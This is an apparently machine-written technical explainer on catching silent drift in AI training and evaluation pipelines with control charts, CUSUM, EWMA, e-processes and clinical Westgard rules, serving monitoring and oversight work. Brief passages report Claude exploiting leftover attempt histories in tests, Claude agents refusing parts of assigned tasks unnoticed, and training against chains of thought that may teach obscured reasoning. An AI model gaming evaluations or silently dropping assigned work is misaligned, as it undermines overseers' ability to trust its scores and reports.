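# Detecting silent drift in automated AI training and evaluation pipelines

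## How an automated training pipeline can get worse without an alarm

Developers of large language models now use other models for much of the routine work of training. These models write, sort and label practice examples, then grade the finished model. The chain of programs that does this is called a training and evaluation pipeline. *Drift* is a lasting change in what a process produces, or in how a measuring instrument scores its output. Drift is *silent* when it triggers no error, failed test or existing alarm, so every step reports success while the results get worse. Engineers drew the first control charts (graphs of a repeated measurement, with limits on how far it should vary) to detect drift in factories in the 1920s, and clinical laboratories later adapted them to blood tests. Many of these methods also work for AI pipelines, but some do not.

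### How much of the work AI systems do

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how far they have automated their own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* measures the use of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time was below the human total. Writing code was the largest use in January and has grown since, and use for technical help and monitoring experiments has also increased notably. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge, and human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

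AI does much of the grading too. OpenAI uses an "agentic classifier" to estimate how often its agents succeed, and Anthropic uses a *judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs, for the same purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models as part of the training data, and deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods. An automated audit provides some of the evidence on how the finished models behave.

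People are still involved at some points. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic still uses crowd workers to choose between outputs and to test for safety. Agent-hours and lines of code are also a poor guide to how many training examples and grades a person reads, which is what matters most here.

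The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR also discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Even the lower figures matter for drift, because a faster pipeline processes more batches between human checks.

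### One batch through the pipeline

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better code and orders a batch of 10,000 programming exercises with solutions.

A generator model writes the training exercises, and its output depends on the model version, the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how much randomness goes into each word) and the list of topics that seeds the exercises. A provider can update the model without changing its name, and a colleague can tidy the prompt without thinking of it as a change. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* measured the effect that such tidying can have. When the prompt spelled out the required output format, 8 of 48 outputs broke it, compared with 34 of 48 when the prompt left the format implicit. The mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. A format check would catch that failure, but it would miss exercises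 that became easier or more alike while keeping a valid format.

Next a filter drops duplicates and poor examples. Even if its threshold stays fixed, a change in the incoming material can change which kinds of exercise survive. The filter can also fail to run, and the next program receives the same output as if it had run and found nothing to remove. A safety filter at Anthropic failed in roughly this way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the problem had still not been fixed when the company published its first risk report in February 2026. That filter screened conversations rather than selecting training data, but its absence also produced no errors.

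The surviving exercises go to a judge, whose scores become labels or rewards. The judge's model version and prompt can change, and so can the code that decides which part of an output the judge receives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a case of the latter. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to the reward function that scores its outputs in training. Developers try to keep chains of thought out of the reward function's input because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals little. The error didn't cause a crash because chains of thought are text, which the reward function accepts. It went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet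 4.6.

Then the developer trains a model on the result. The training program fits whatever labels it receives, so the training loss, the usual sign of a healthy run, can fall about as smoothly on bad labels as on good ones. A news report on Webull describes a data bug that caused Claude Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours it was only meant to learn to flag. Anthropic caught the bug during training.

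The code that grades a new model is as easy to get wrong as the earlier stages of the pipeline. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether a model can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95% after the fixes and with a less restrictive set of tools around the model. Errors can also inflate scores, as in some internal tests where Claude gained an advantage by reading the history of earlier attempts, which had not been cleared from the test environment. Even the record of which grader produced a score can be wrong. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected its description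 of a grading change that it had not yet incorporated in the published runs.

Finally, the score decides what the generator writes next. If the new model did badly on recursion, the following batch contains more recursion.

Ordinary software tests miss most of this drift. They check that a known input gives the expected output, or that the file has 10,000 rows, each score lies between 1 and 10 and the job finished. These checks still pass when a judge becomes lenient, because the fault is in the average over thousands of valid records and no single record is wrong enough to fail. Adding more layers of checking doesn't guarantee detection either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A job marked as finished may also be incomplete. The article on Webull mentions Claude agents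 that refused parts of an assigned task, which nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

### Three changes that look the same on a dashboard

A dashboard usually shows one number per evaluation, and that number mixes three things. Write it as

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

where each w is the share of inputs of a given type and each s is the average mark for the model's outputs on that type. The w's describe the inputs. The s's depend on the model and on the evaluator together.

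If 70% of the tasks are easy, with a 95% pass rate, and 30% are hard, with a 55% pass rate, the overall score is 83%. If the mix shifts to half and half, the score drops to 75%, although the model and the grader haven't changed. The score would also be 75% if the model got eight points worse on both types, or if the grader began to reject correct answers for having too few decimals. A worse model has to be retrained and a faulty grader repaired, but a change in the task mix may require no action.

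The published charts are openly ambiguous in this way. Anthropic warns beside its graph of Claude's success rate that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations. OpenAI excludes tasks from its success rates when its classifier is uncertain of the outcome. This is sensible, but if the classifier began marking more or fewer tasks as uncertain, the set of tasks being averaged would change, and so would the rate.

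Changing the judge prompt can move an evaluation score from one end of the scale to the other, even when the outputs being scored stay the same. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, ChatGPT scored the same eight stored Gemini outputs under successive versions of the judge prompt. The mean score was 0 out of 10 with the first version, 8 with the second and 10 with the third. Eight outputs from one pairing of models are too few to show how common such jumps are.

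If a model gets slightly worse while its judge gets slightly more lenient, the two changes can cancel out and the score stays flat. This may be more dangerous than an eight-point drop, which most teams would investigate, because hardly anyone investigates a flat score.

### Ordinary variation and causes worth looking for

Scores vary even when nothing in the pipeline has changed. Language models sample their words at random, so a task that passed yesterday can fail today. If a model passes each of 200 independent tasks with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of the overall score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so scores from 74% to 86% are unremarkable. This ordinary variation comes from many small influences, none of which is worth tracking down. Quality engineers contrast it with an *assignable cause*, a specific change that someone could find and reverse, such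 as a new judge prompt.

The formula is only a starting point, because it can overestimate or underestimate the variation on real test sets. Anthropic points out that each task has its own success rate. If half of the 200 tasks always pass and the other half pass 60% of the time, the average is still 80%, but repeated runs vary by only 2.4 points. Trials that share a machine short of memory tend to fail together, which makes the spread wider than the formula predicts. Measuring the variation is therefore safer than relying on the formula. The *baseline* is the mean and spread of a measurement, recorded while the developer judged the process healthy. A process that varies only as much as its baseline predicts is *in control*, even if its results are consistently bad.

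Any alarm limit trades false alarms against missed drift. If a team checks 40 measurements once a day, and these vary independently and follow a normal distribution, limits two standard deviations either side of the baseline mean will produce nearly two false alarms a day, and the team will probably soon stop reading them. Limits at three standard deviations cut this to about one every nine days, but they also delay detection. A lasting fall of one standard deviation, which is about three points in the 200-task example, takes on average about 44 daily checks to cross the wider limit, against about six for the narrower one. Using more tasks reduces the noise. With 2,000 tasks the standard deviation is 0.9 points, so a three-point fall stands out in a single run. But every extra task takes computing time, and also a person's time if someone has to supply the correct answer.

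The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Holding back a batch of exercises for an afternoon does little harm, but a bad batch that is discovered only after a training run does much more, and if the pipeline reuses its own output, the damage carries over into later runs.

### Why feedback makes a small error last

A training pipeline is a loop, so one error can affect later rounds. The judge's error enters the labels, the labels shape the model, and the model may write or grade the next batch. In a one-way process, a faulty measurement would spoil only one report, and the next good measurement would replace it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop in which a reward for playful style led to a verbal habit, and text containing that habit then became training data.

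A simple model shows the arithmetic. Let e be the accumulated error, let each round add a fresh error b, and let a fraction a of the old error survive into the next round:

e(next) = a × e + b.

Assume each training round multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds b points of new error. If a is 0.8 and b is one point, the total error climbs towards b / (1 − a), or five points, although no single round adds more than one. Three rounds after developers fix the source of the new error, more than half of the five points remain. If a is 1 or more, nothing in the loop stops the error from growing. Real pipelines will not follow such a simple equation, and developers can lower a by mixing in fresh human data or restarting from an older model.

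Even a team that monitors closely can miss this decline if, like many teams, it compares each new model with its predecessor. In the loop above, those differences are at most one point, well within the ordinary variation of a 200-task test. Every comparison therefore passes, even as the total decline reaches five points. Only a comparison with a fixed earlier baseline would show the decline. Even that fails if the evaluator makes the same mistake as the judge, because it will then score the growing error as an improvement.

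### Why factories and clinical laboratories are useful precedents

Factories and hospital laboratories both run high-volume processes whose individual results nobody can verify. A factory cannot test every fuse, because the test destroys the fuse. A hospital laboratory may report thousands of blood results in a day, and no one knows the true potassium level in any of the patients' samples. Both therefore monitor the process as a whole. A factory measures small samples at regular intervals and plots them against limits based on its past measurements. A laboratory includes control samples whose expected values it already knows, and withholds patients' results when the controls come out wrong. An AI developer with a million machine-written labels is in much the same position, because it cannot read them all, and reading a few shows little unless there is a baseline to compare them with.

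## Control charts and sequential tests

A *control set* is a fixed collection of items with known answers or scores that a team runs repeatedly to check a process or an evaluator. Suppose the developer who ordered the programming exercises keeps a control set of 400 tasks, each with its own tests, and has the generator model solve them all every morning. While the process was working properly, the model passed 80% on average. If the tasks are independent, the binomial formula gives the daily pass rate a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points.

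One night the provider swaps in a cheaper version of the model under the same name, and the true pass rate falls by one standard deviation, to 78%. The pass rates on the next ten mornings are 78.5, 77, 79, 76.5, 78, 77.5, 79.5, 76.5, 78 and 77%. Any one of these scores would have been ordinary for the old model. It is hard to find a rule that raises an alarm on the ten together but rarely does so in months when nothing has changed.

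*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes monitoring deployed models in much the same way. Each interaction gets a score for correctness, refusal or any other property worth tracking. A statistic summarises the scores so far, and an alarm is raised the first time it crosses a threshold. The standard control charts differ mainly in which statistic they use.

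### The Shewhart chart

Walter Shewhart's original chart uses the latest score and nothing else. It raises an alarm when

x_t < mean − 3 sd or x_t > mean + 3 sd,

where x_t is the score at check t, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) come from the baseline. Here the limits are 74% and 86%, and none of the ten scores comes near them.

The usual measure of a control chart is its *average run length*, the mean number of checks before it raises an alarm. This should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. If each check independently has probability p of raising an alarm, the average run length is 1/p. For a normally distributed score with no shift, p is 0.27% on the standard chart, which gives the run length of 370.4 quoted in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010). After the fall to 78%, a drop of one standard deviation, the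 lower limit is only two standard deviations below the new mean. The chance of crossing it rises to about 2.3% per check, so the average run length falls to 44 checks.

Detection can take much longer than this average. Half of all such shifts would trigger an alarm within about 30 mornings, but one in ten would take 100 or more, and the developer may have trained several models by then.

The chart is slow because it tests each score separately. All ten scores in the example are below 80%, which would happen only about once in a thousand times with a healthy process, but the Shewhart rule doesn't use that information. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that in medical AI, too, the chart catches large shifts but doesn't account for how the scores develop over time.

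### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, combines the latest score with the earlier ones:

z_t = λ x_t + (1 − λ) z_(t−1).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest score. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform* (2021) starts the average at the target value, which here is the baseline mean of 80%. With λ = 0.2, today's score has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16%, the day before's 12.8%, and so on.

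Averaging cancels out some of the noise, so the limits can be tighter. Once the chart has run for a while, the standard deviation of z_t is that of a single score multiplied by √(λ / (2 − λ)). For λ = 0.2 this factor is one third, so z_t has a standard deviation of about 0.67 points, and limits three of these standard deviations from the mean lie at 78% and 82%. On the first of the ten mornings, z_t is 0.2 × 78.5 + 0.8 × 80 = 79.7. It then falls unevenly towards 78% and crosses the lower limit on the tenth morning, at 77.9%. With these settings, the chart runs for an average of more than 500 checks between false alarms and takes an average of about 11 to detect a fall of one single-score standard deviation.

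A smaller λ averages over more days, which makes small shifts easier to detect but delays detection of large ones. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) compared three values of λ. For a shift of half a standard deviation, λ = 0.152 performed best and λ = 0.25 did relatively poorly, but for a shift of two standard deviations, λ = 0.25 had the shortest delays.

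### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is slightly older. According to *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026), Page introduced it in 1954 and Roberts introduced the EWMA in 1959. Instead of averaging the scores, a CUSUM adds up how far they fall short:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (mean − x_t)/sd − k).

Each morning the developer works out how many standard deviations the score lies below the baseline, subtracts an allowance k, and adds the result to a running total C. If C would fall below zero, the developer sets it to zero so that a good week can't offset a later decline. The chart alarms when C exceeds a threshold h.

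With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the first score of 78.5% is 0.75 standard deviations low, so C becomes 0.25. The second, 77%, is 1.5 standard deviations low and adds 1. The seventh morning's score of 79.5% is only 0.25 low, less than the allowance, so C falls by 0.25. C passes 5 on the ninth morning.

| Morning | Pass rate (%) | EWMA (alarm below 78) | CUSUM (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 79.70 | 0.25 |
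| 2 | 77.0 | 79.16 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 79.13 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 78.60 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 78.48 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 78.29 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 79.5 | 78.53 | 3.50 |
| 8 | 76.5 | 78.12 | 4.75 |
| 9 | 78.0 | 78.10 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 77.88 | 6.25 |

The allowance, k, determines which shifts the chart is best at finding. In a healthy process the average shortfall is zero, so C loses k per check on average and stays near the floor. After a fall of one standard deviation, C gains 1 − k per check on average. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says to set k to half the shift one wants to catch, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. With this setting, the chart detects a shift of that size at least as soon as any other chart with the same run length before the shift.

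The chart subtracts 0.5 because it compares two explanations of each score: either the mean has fallen by one standard deviation, or it hasn't fallen. If a score is z standard deviations below the expected mean, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first explanation to its probability under the second is z − 0.5, which is the amount the chart adds each morning. A CUSUM is therefore a running total of the evidence for a particular shift, reset to zero whenever it would become negative.

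### Comparing the run lengths

The formula above detects only falls. Most teams would also want to know about rises, because an unexplained rise in the pass rate may mean that the tests have broken or the answers have leaked. A second sum with the sign reversed detects rises. According to tables from the statistics company SAS, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the one-sided chart averages 931 checks before a false alarm and the two-sided chart averages 465. Both take about 10 checks to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

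The table compares the two-sided CUSUM with a Shewhart chart for several sizes of fall. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, and the Shewhart figures come from the normal distribution.

| True pass rate | Fall in standard deviations | Shewhart: average checks to alarm | CUSUM: average checks to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 79% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 78% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 77% | 1.5 | 15 | 5.8 |
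| 76% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 74% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and still detects a one-point fall about four times as fast. The Shewhart chart is faster only when the shift is large, and then by less than one check. The CUSUM is therefore the better default for detecting slow decline in a training pipeline. A team that also worries about sudden breakage can run both, with the Shewhart limits widened to 3.5 standard deviations, where they would add only about one false alarm in 2,150 checks.

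Statisticians have proposed many refinements of these charts, but a team can probably ignore most of them. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) corrected the alarm limits in an earlier comparison between the plain CUSUM and versions with extra alarm rules, re-ran it, and found no convincing reason to give up the plain chart with k = 0.5.

All these run lengths depend on three assumptions: successive checks are independent, the baseline is meant to stay constant, and the standard deviation is correct. A training pipeline doesn't guarantee the first two, and the third is false in the running example.

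### How much a fixed set of items really varies

The binomial figure of 2 points is too large because each task has its own pass rate. Suppose 280 of the 400 tasks always pass, 40 always fail and 80 pass half the time. The average pass rate is still 80%, but only the last 80 tasks can change from one morning to the next. The number of passes therefore has a variance of 80 × 0.25 = 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5 tasks, or 1.1 points.

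Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. *Prediction variance* arises because the model answers the same question differently on different occasions, and *data variance* because some questions are harder than others. For pass-or-fail tasks with individual pass rates p_i and average p,

p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i.

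In the example, this is 0.16 = 0.05 + 0.11. The binomial formula uses the whole 0.16, which is correct when each check draws new tasks. When the tasks are fixed, the 0.11 does not contribute to differences between runs.

Real models show a gap of about this size. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. A binomial interval was typically 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set of problems, with a range of 1.55 to 4.5 across models. For a claim about new problems, the same interval was about half as wide as it should have been. The researchers requested a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes answers fairly repeatable. In comparisons between pairs of models, Wang found that prediction noise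 usually outweighed data noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, so the binomial interval may be closer to correct at those temperatures.

Limits that are too wide produce fewer false alarms, but they can greatly delay detection. With a true standard deviation of 1.1 points, a Shewhart chart with limits at 74% and 86% would take over 5,000 daily checks on average to detect the fall to 78%. With the correct limits, at about 76.6% and 83.4%, it would take about nine. The same mistake delays the CUSUM much less, because the shortfalls keep adding up. It would alarm after about 11 checks with an assumed standard deviation of 2 points, compared with four or five using the correct figure.

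It is just as easy to underestimate the standard deviation. If the estimate is 20% too small, limits meant to be three standard deviations from the mean are really at 2.4, and false alarms come about every 61 checks instead of every 370. An error of that size is typical when the estimate comes from only two weeks of daily totals.

Repeat runs give a better estimate of the score's standard deviation if the team keeps the result for each task. The team calculates each task's variance across the runs, averages these variances and divides by the number of tasks to get the variance of the mean score. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual questions. For the 400-task example, three runs would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 3%. Zhou and Wen's group also recommend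 a pilot of two or three runs.

The question-by-question method misses the extra variation from many tasks failing together, for example on an overloaded server, so it helps to compute the spread of the daily totals as well. If that spread is clearly larger than expected from the repeat runs, something is affecting many tasks at once, and the chart should use the larger figure until someone finds the cause.

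Wang objects to reporting prediction noise alone, because most people who read a benchmark score care about the underlying ability rather than those particular questions. That objection is right for a leaderboard, but a control chart only has to show whether the process has changed on these 400 tasks, so prediction noise is the relevant measure. The chart therefore cannot detect a decline on kinds of task that the control set leaves out.

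Setting alarm limits directly from past data avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it takes a lot of data. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) discusses an earlier EWMA method for predictive models that sets its limit this way and needs far more than 1,000 held-out observations for a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Wu and Apley replace most of those observations by resampling from the training set.

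### Building an e-process from bets

With the charts above, developers check the control set once per full run. A developer who has just received a new model version may want to check after every task and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a z-test repeated at every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of streams without drift. The developer can instead use an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time without raising the false-alarm probability above its stated limit.

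It is easiest to understand as a bet. Someone claims that the model's pass rate is at least 80%, and a sceptic who starts with one unit of money bets against the claim. If the pass rate is exactly 80%, the model fails one task in five, so fair odds on a failure are four to one. Before each task, the sceptic stakes an eighth of her money on a failure. If the model passes, she keeps 0.875 of her money. If it fails, she wins four times her stake, which multiplies her money by 1 + 4/8 = 1.5.

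At a pass rate of 80%, the expected multiplier is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.

If the pass rate is above 80%, the expected multiplier is below 1 (about 0.94 at a 90% pass rate). So as long as the claim is true, the sceptic cannot expect to make money, whenever she stops. A large gain is therefore evidence against the claim, and her current wealth M_t measures the strength of that evidence.

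*Ville's inequality* turns this into a limit on false alarms. If the claim is true, then for any α between 0 and 1

P(M_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose the sceptic stops betting as soon as she has at least 20 units. Her expected wealth is still at most 1, so her probability of reaching 20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, those cases alone would bring her expected wealth above 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. The true false-alarm probability here is a little under 5%, because a failure can take her past 20 rather than exactly to it.

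Now suppose the new version passes only 70% of the tasks. The logarithm of the sceptic's wealth then grows on average by

0.7 × ln 0.875 + 0.3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.0282

per task. She needs ln 20, or about 3.0, so she gets there after roughly 106 tasks, about a quarter of the control set. This number varies a lot, with a standard deviation of around 90 tasks. Eight failures in a row at the start would be enough.

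The multipliers 0.875 and 1.5 are the probabilities of a pass and a failure at a pass rate of 70% divided by those at 80% (0.7/0.8 and 0.3/0.2). *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) calls this likelihood ratio the simplest choice for testing one distribution against another. The bet therefore suits a fall to about 70%. If the true rate is above about 75.2%, the sceptic's wealth shrinks in the long run, even when the claim is false, as it is at 78%. To detect a fall to 78%, she should bet less, with multipliers of 0.975 and 1.1. These also average 1 at a pass rate of 80%, but she then needs about 2,450 tasks, or six full runs of the set.

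If she doesn't know how large the fall is, she can put half her money on each of these two strategies. The combined wealth is still a valid e-process. In the worst case she loses one half, so the other has to double once more, which takes about 25 extra tasks for a fall to 70% and about 570 for a fall to 78%. She can also change her stake, as long as she sets it before seeing each result. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) go much further by having a language model use the data so far to propose what kind of change to bet on next.

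The argument requires each new result to have at least an 80% chance of being a pass, given everything that came before. A fixed control set can break this requirement if the tasks are run in order. If the hard tasks are at the end, the sceptic can make money there although nothing has changed. Drawing each task at random from all 400, with repeats allowed, solves the problem because each draw then passes with a probability equal to the average pass rate. The proof in *CELEUS* (2026), which applies e-processes to language model evaluation, also treats the pool of questions as fixed and relies only on random selection. But random draws bring back the variation in difficulty that running the full set had removed, so each task in the e-process carries the larger binomial noise.

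The 80% is also an estimate. If the healthy rate was really 79%, the expected multiplier is 1.006 per task, and the 5% limit no longer holds. A cautious team would test a slightly weaker claim, such as 78%, and accept slower detection. Li's monitor for the evaluated system leaves such a margin.

### A mean time between false alarms, or a limit on ever having one

A Shewhart chart with an average run length of 370 checks will eventually raise a false alarm, and the chance of one within a year of daily checks is about 63%. By Ville's inequality, the e-process with a threshold of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one, even if it runs for decades.

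The average run length also reveals little about when false alarms come. A chart that alarmed on its first check half the time and on check 739 otherwise would be useless, but its average run length would also be 370. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, makes this point about run lengths in general and studies a class of methods that rules out such cases. With an *e-detector* set for an average run length of at least b, the probability of a false alarm within the first t checks is at most t/b. For b = 370 and 30 checks, this bound is about 8%.

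In exchange for its stricter guarantee, the e-process is slower to detect a change that comes late, because the sceptic mostly loses while the model is healthy. After 400 tasks at a pass rate of 80%, she typically has about 0.00003 units left. If the pass rate then drops to 70%, she needs about 470 tasks to reach 20 units, compared with 106 if the rate had been 70% from the start. A longer healthy period increases the delay.

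The CUSUM avoids this by giving the sceptic new money. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the chart as a product,

M_t = (likelihood ratio of x_t) × max(M_(t−1), 1),

so that whenever her wealth falls below one unit, she starts the next bet with one unit again. Taking logarithms gives the earlier formula for C_t, apart from the point at which the floor applies, which makes no difference to the alarms. The new money keeps the chart ready for a late change, but it also means that she will reach any threshold eventually, even when nothing is wrong. The 5% limit is therefore lost and only a run length remains.

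Shin and colleagues prove that an alarm threshold of b guarantees an average run length of at least b, without assuming normally distributed scores. This bound can be far below the actual average. A CUSUM threshold of h = 5 corresponds to a wealth of e⁵, or about 148, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least 148 checks between false alarms. SAS's table gives 931 for the same one-sided chart with normal scores. A team that trusts its baseline can use the tabulated threshold and detect changes sooner, while a team whose scores don't look normal may prefer to rely on the theorem.

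A CUSUM is usually the better choice for a daily control set with no planned end, because an occasional false alarm takes an hour of someone's time and a change must be caught even if it comes late. An e-process suits a question with a definite start, such as whether to accept a new model version, especially when a false alarm would block a release. Starting a new e-process every Monday makes it work much like a chart, with a false alarm in at most one week in 20 on average. A team that tests 40 measurements at once and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm among them has to raise each threshold from 20 to 800. In the example, detecting a fall to 70% then takes about 237 tasks instead of about 106.

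## Quality control in clinical laboratories and what its control samples miss

Clinical laboratories usually take their control samples from a large commercial batch of serum that stays stable for months. A technician runs them on the same analyser as the patients' samples. Most laboratories use at least two controls, one with a normal concentration and one with an abnormal one, because an analyser can be accurate at one concentration but not at another.

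A developer can check a judge in the same way. Suppose a judge scores programming solutions from 1 to 10, and before each batch it also scores two control sets, one of 50 good solutions and one of 50 flawed ones. When the judge was working correctly, the good set averaged 8.0 with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.1 between runs, and the flawed set averaged 4.0 with an SD of 0.2. Both averages should rise if the judge becomes lenient, but if it stops detecting bugs, only the flawed set's average may rise. A developer who used only good solutions as controls would then miss the fault.

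### Levey-Jennings charts and the Westgard rules

The technician plots each control result on a *Levey-Jennings chart*, which is Shewhart's chart with lines added at one and two standard deviations from the mean, besides the usual ones at three. To put both controls on one chart, the laboratory subtracts each control's mean from its result and divides the difference by that control's standard deviation. A good set that averages 8.22 then appears at +2.2.

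A laboratory should calculate the mean and standard deviation from its own measurements. Westgard QC's *FAQ's about Multirule QC* describes a laboratory whose control results formed an almost straight line, far inside the manufacturer's limits. Manufacturers may set those limits to suit most of their machines in the field, which makes them too wide for any single machine. A developer who took the spread of a judge's scores from someone else's published evaluation could also set limits that are too wide.

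Control limits set at two standard deviations stop too many healthy runs. A normally distributed control falls outside them 4.6% of the time. With two controls per run, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.9545², or 8.9%, and with four it is 17%. Limits at three standard deviations stop far fewer healthy runs but miss many real faults.

In 1981, the clinical chemist James Westgard and colleagues published a compromise that uses several rules at once, each of which rarely rejects a healthy run. In the usual shorthand, the first figure is the number of control results and the second part is the limit they must all exceed to trigger the rule. *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* defines the original six as follows.

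| Rule | Condition | Error it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | One control is more than 2 SD from the mean | None in particular: a warning to check the other rules |
| 1_3s | One control is more than 3 SD from the mean | Random error, or a large shift |
| 2_2s | Two consecutive controls are more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side | Systematic error |
| R_4s | Within one run, one control is above +2 SD and another below −2 SD | Random error |
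| 4_1s | Four consecutive controls are more than 1 SD from the mean on the same side | Small systematic error |
| 10_x | Ten consecutive controls are on the same side of the mean | Small, lasting systematic error |

A *systematic error* moves results in one direction, as a badly calibrated analyser or a reworded judge prompt might. A *random error* scatters them more widely, as bubbles in a reagent or a higher sampling temperature in a judge can. The rules that require several results on the same side respond mostly to systematic error, because random scatter seldom produces such a run.

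The procedure resembles medical diagnosis, where a doctor may follow a sensitive screening test with a more specific one to avoid treating healthy people. The 1_2s warning is the screening test. The other five rules are confirmatory tests, and breaking any one of the five is enough to reject the run.

In the invented series below, the judge scores both control sets before each of nine batches. Distances from the mean, in standard deviations, are in brackets.

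| Batch | Good set | Flawed set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.05 (+0.5) | 3.90 (−0.5) | Accept |
| 2 | 8.22 (+2.2) | 4.08 (+0.4) | 1_2s warning, accept |
| 3 | 7.94 (−0.6) | 3.32 (−3.4) | Reject: 1_3s |
| 4 | 7.96 (−0.4) | 4.06 (+0.3) | Accept |
| 5 | 8.23 (+2.3) | 3.54 (−2.3) | Reject: R_4s |
| 6 | 8.08 (+0.8) | 4.22 (+1.1) | Accept |
| 7 | 8.12 (+1.2) | 4.28 (+1.4) | Accept |
| 8 | 8.13 (+1.3) | 4.24 (+1.2) | Reject: 4_1s |
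| 9 | 8.21 (+2.1) | 4.48 (+2.4) | Reject: 2_2s and 4_1s |

The warning in batch 2 is probably chance, since about one in eleven healthy batches produces a warning. In batch 3 the flawed set's score drops too far to be chance, perhaps because a program cut off several solutions before the judge saw them. In batch 5 the scores of the two sets move apart. The textbook interpretation is random error, but the judge may instead have started to use more of the scale, marking good work up and bad work down. The developer would have to look at individual scores to distinguish this systematic change from random error.

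From batch 6 onwards the judge is slightly lenient. By batch 8 the last four results are all more than one standard deviation high, which breaks 4_1s. Westgard's original procedure would have let one more batch of labels through, because a technician checks the other rules only after a 1_2s warning, and there is none until batch 9. The warning step was meant to save technicians from checking every rule by hand, and Westgard QC drops it when a computer does the checking. The 10_x rule would have needed a tenth batch.

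After rejecting a batch, the developer should exclude all its control results from the baseline, including those that looked normal. Otherwise each fault widens the limits a little and makes the next one harder to detect.

### Which rules are worth having

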